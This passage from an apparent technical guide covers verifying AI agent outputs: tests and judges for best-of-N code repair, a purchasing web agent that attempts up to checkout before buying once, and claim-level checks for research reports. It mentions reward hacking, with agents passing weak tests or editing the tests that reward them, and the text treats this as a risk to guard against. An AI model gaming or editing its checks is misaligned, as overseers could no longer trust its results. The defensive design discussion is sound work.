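Here a program can check success, at least roughly, and a sandbox can restore the files. The first version should be a policy that makes several attempts, with the project's tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first attempt that passes saves compute and does no worse than choosing at random among all the attempts that pass. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

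The main risk is that the tests accept wrong programs, and this risk grows as the policy improves. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed one benchmark's ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A team that upgrades its policy should therefore measure again how often its tests accept wrong programs, using stricter tests or human review on a sample.

If the tests cover too little, a judge can help choose among the programs that pass. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), choosing at random among 64 programs gave 66.2% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, choosing with a judge called ARBITER gave 82.6%, and a perfect choice would have given 86.3%. How strict a judge should be depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar found that when an agent had only one attempt, rejecting doubtful patches lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some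 good patches and the agent could not replace them. The best threshold was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more.

For long repairs, whole attempts take a lot of compute, so scoring single actions makes more sense. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) scores the policy's first suggestion and runs it if the score is high. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives and takes the best. If there is money for training, the same tests can supply the reward, provided that the agent can't edit them.

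### A web agent that can make purchases

Best-of-N over complete attempts would place N orders, so the task has to be split at the point where it becomes irreversible. Up to the checkout page, the agent can make several attempts in separate sessions, so that they don't share a basket. The verifier then compares the baskets, and the agent buys once.

No program can check whether a basket is what the user wanted, so the verifier will usually be a judge. The judge should receive the final page, with the item, size, quantity, price and delivery address, and not just the agent's account of them. Its false-positive rate should be measured on recorded attempts before it controls any money. Ordinary code should enforce the few requirements that can be checked exactly, such as a spending limit.

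The threshold for buying depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong purchase does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should buy only when the basket is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right baskets and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy fills the basket correctly 60% of the time, an accepted basket is right 93% of the time, so the agent can buy it. If the policy is right only 20% of the time, an accepted basket is right 69% of the time, so the agent should ask the user.

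A value function is useful for browsing, where the agent can usually go back, but the checkout judge should come first because a wasted click does less harm than a wrong order. Training should use a copy of the shop.

### A research question without an answer key

A report on why a fish population has declined has no exact check, and voting fails too because two good reports won't match word for word. The nearest evidence comes from graduate-level science questions, which have an answer key but can't be checked by running code.

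Hu found that a language model choosing among five answers turned 5 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures in 594 trials. But Iyengar found that a majority of nine judge calls beat a single call by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 with 64. How much the attempts varied probably explains much of the difference. In Hu's data, 88% of the pools contained five identical answers, and a perfect selector would have gained only 3 points. The first check is therefore whether the attempts disagree about anything important. If they don't, the compute is better used on different sources, models or starting hypotheses.

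The next step is to break the reports into claims and run exact checks on the claims that allow them. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, rerun a calculation or test whether a trend still holds when one year's data is left out. Judges can assess the remaining claims, preferably judges that make different mistakes. In *VStress* (2026), five checks whose errors seldom coincided reached a quality score of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for one check repeated five times.

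Someone still has to test the judges on a small set of reports that experts have scored, because a method that works on one task may not work on another. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many verifiers, gave 86% to 93% on maths, well above the judges' 81%. On the science questions it gave about 43%, below a single judge call. If the experts disagree with one another as often as with the judge, the scores can't reliably rank reports of similar quality, and giving a person the few best reports with their disagreements marked is safer. Training a policy on such scores should wait until the judge agrees with experts on new reports, since only that comparison would reveal reward hacking.
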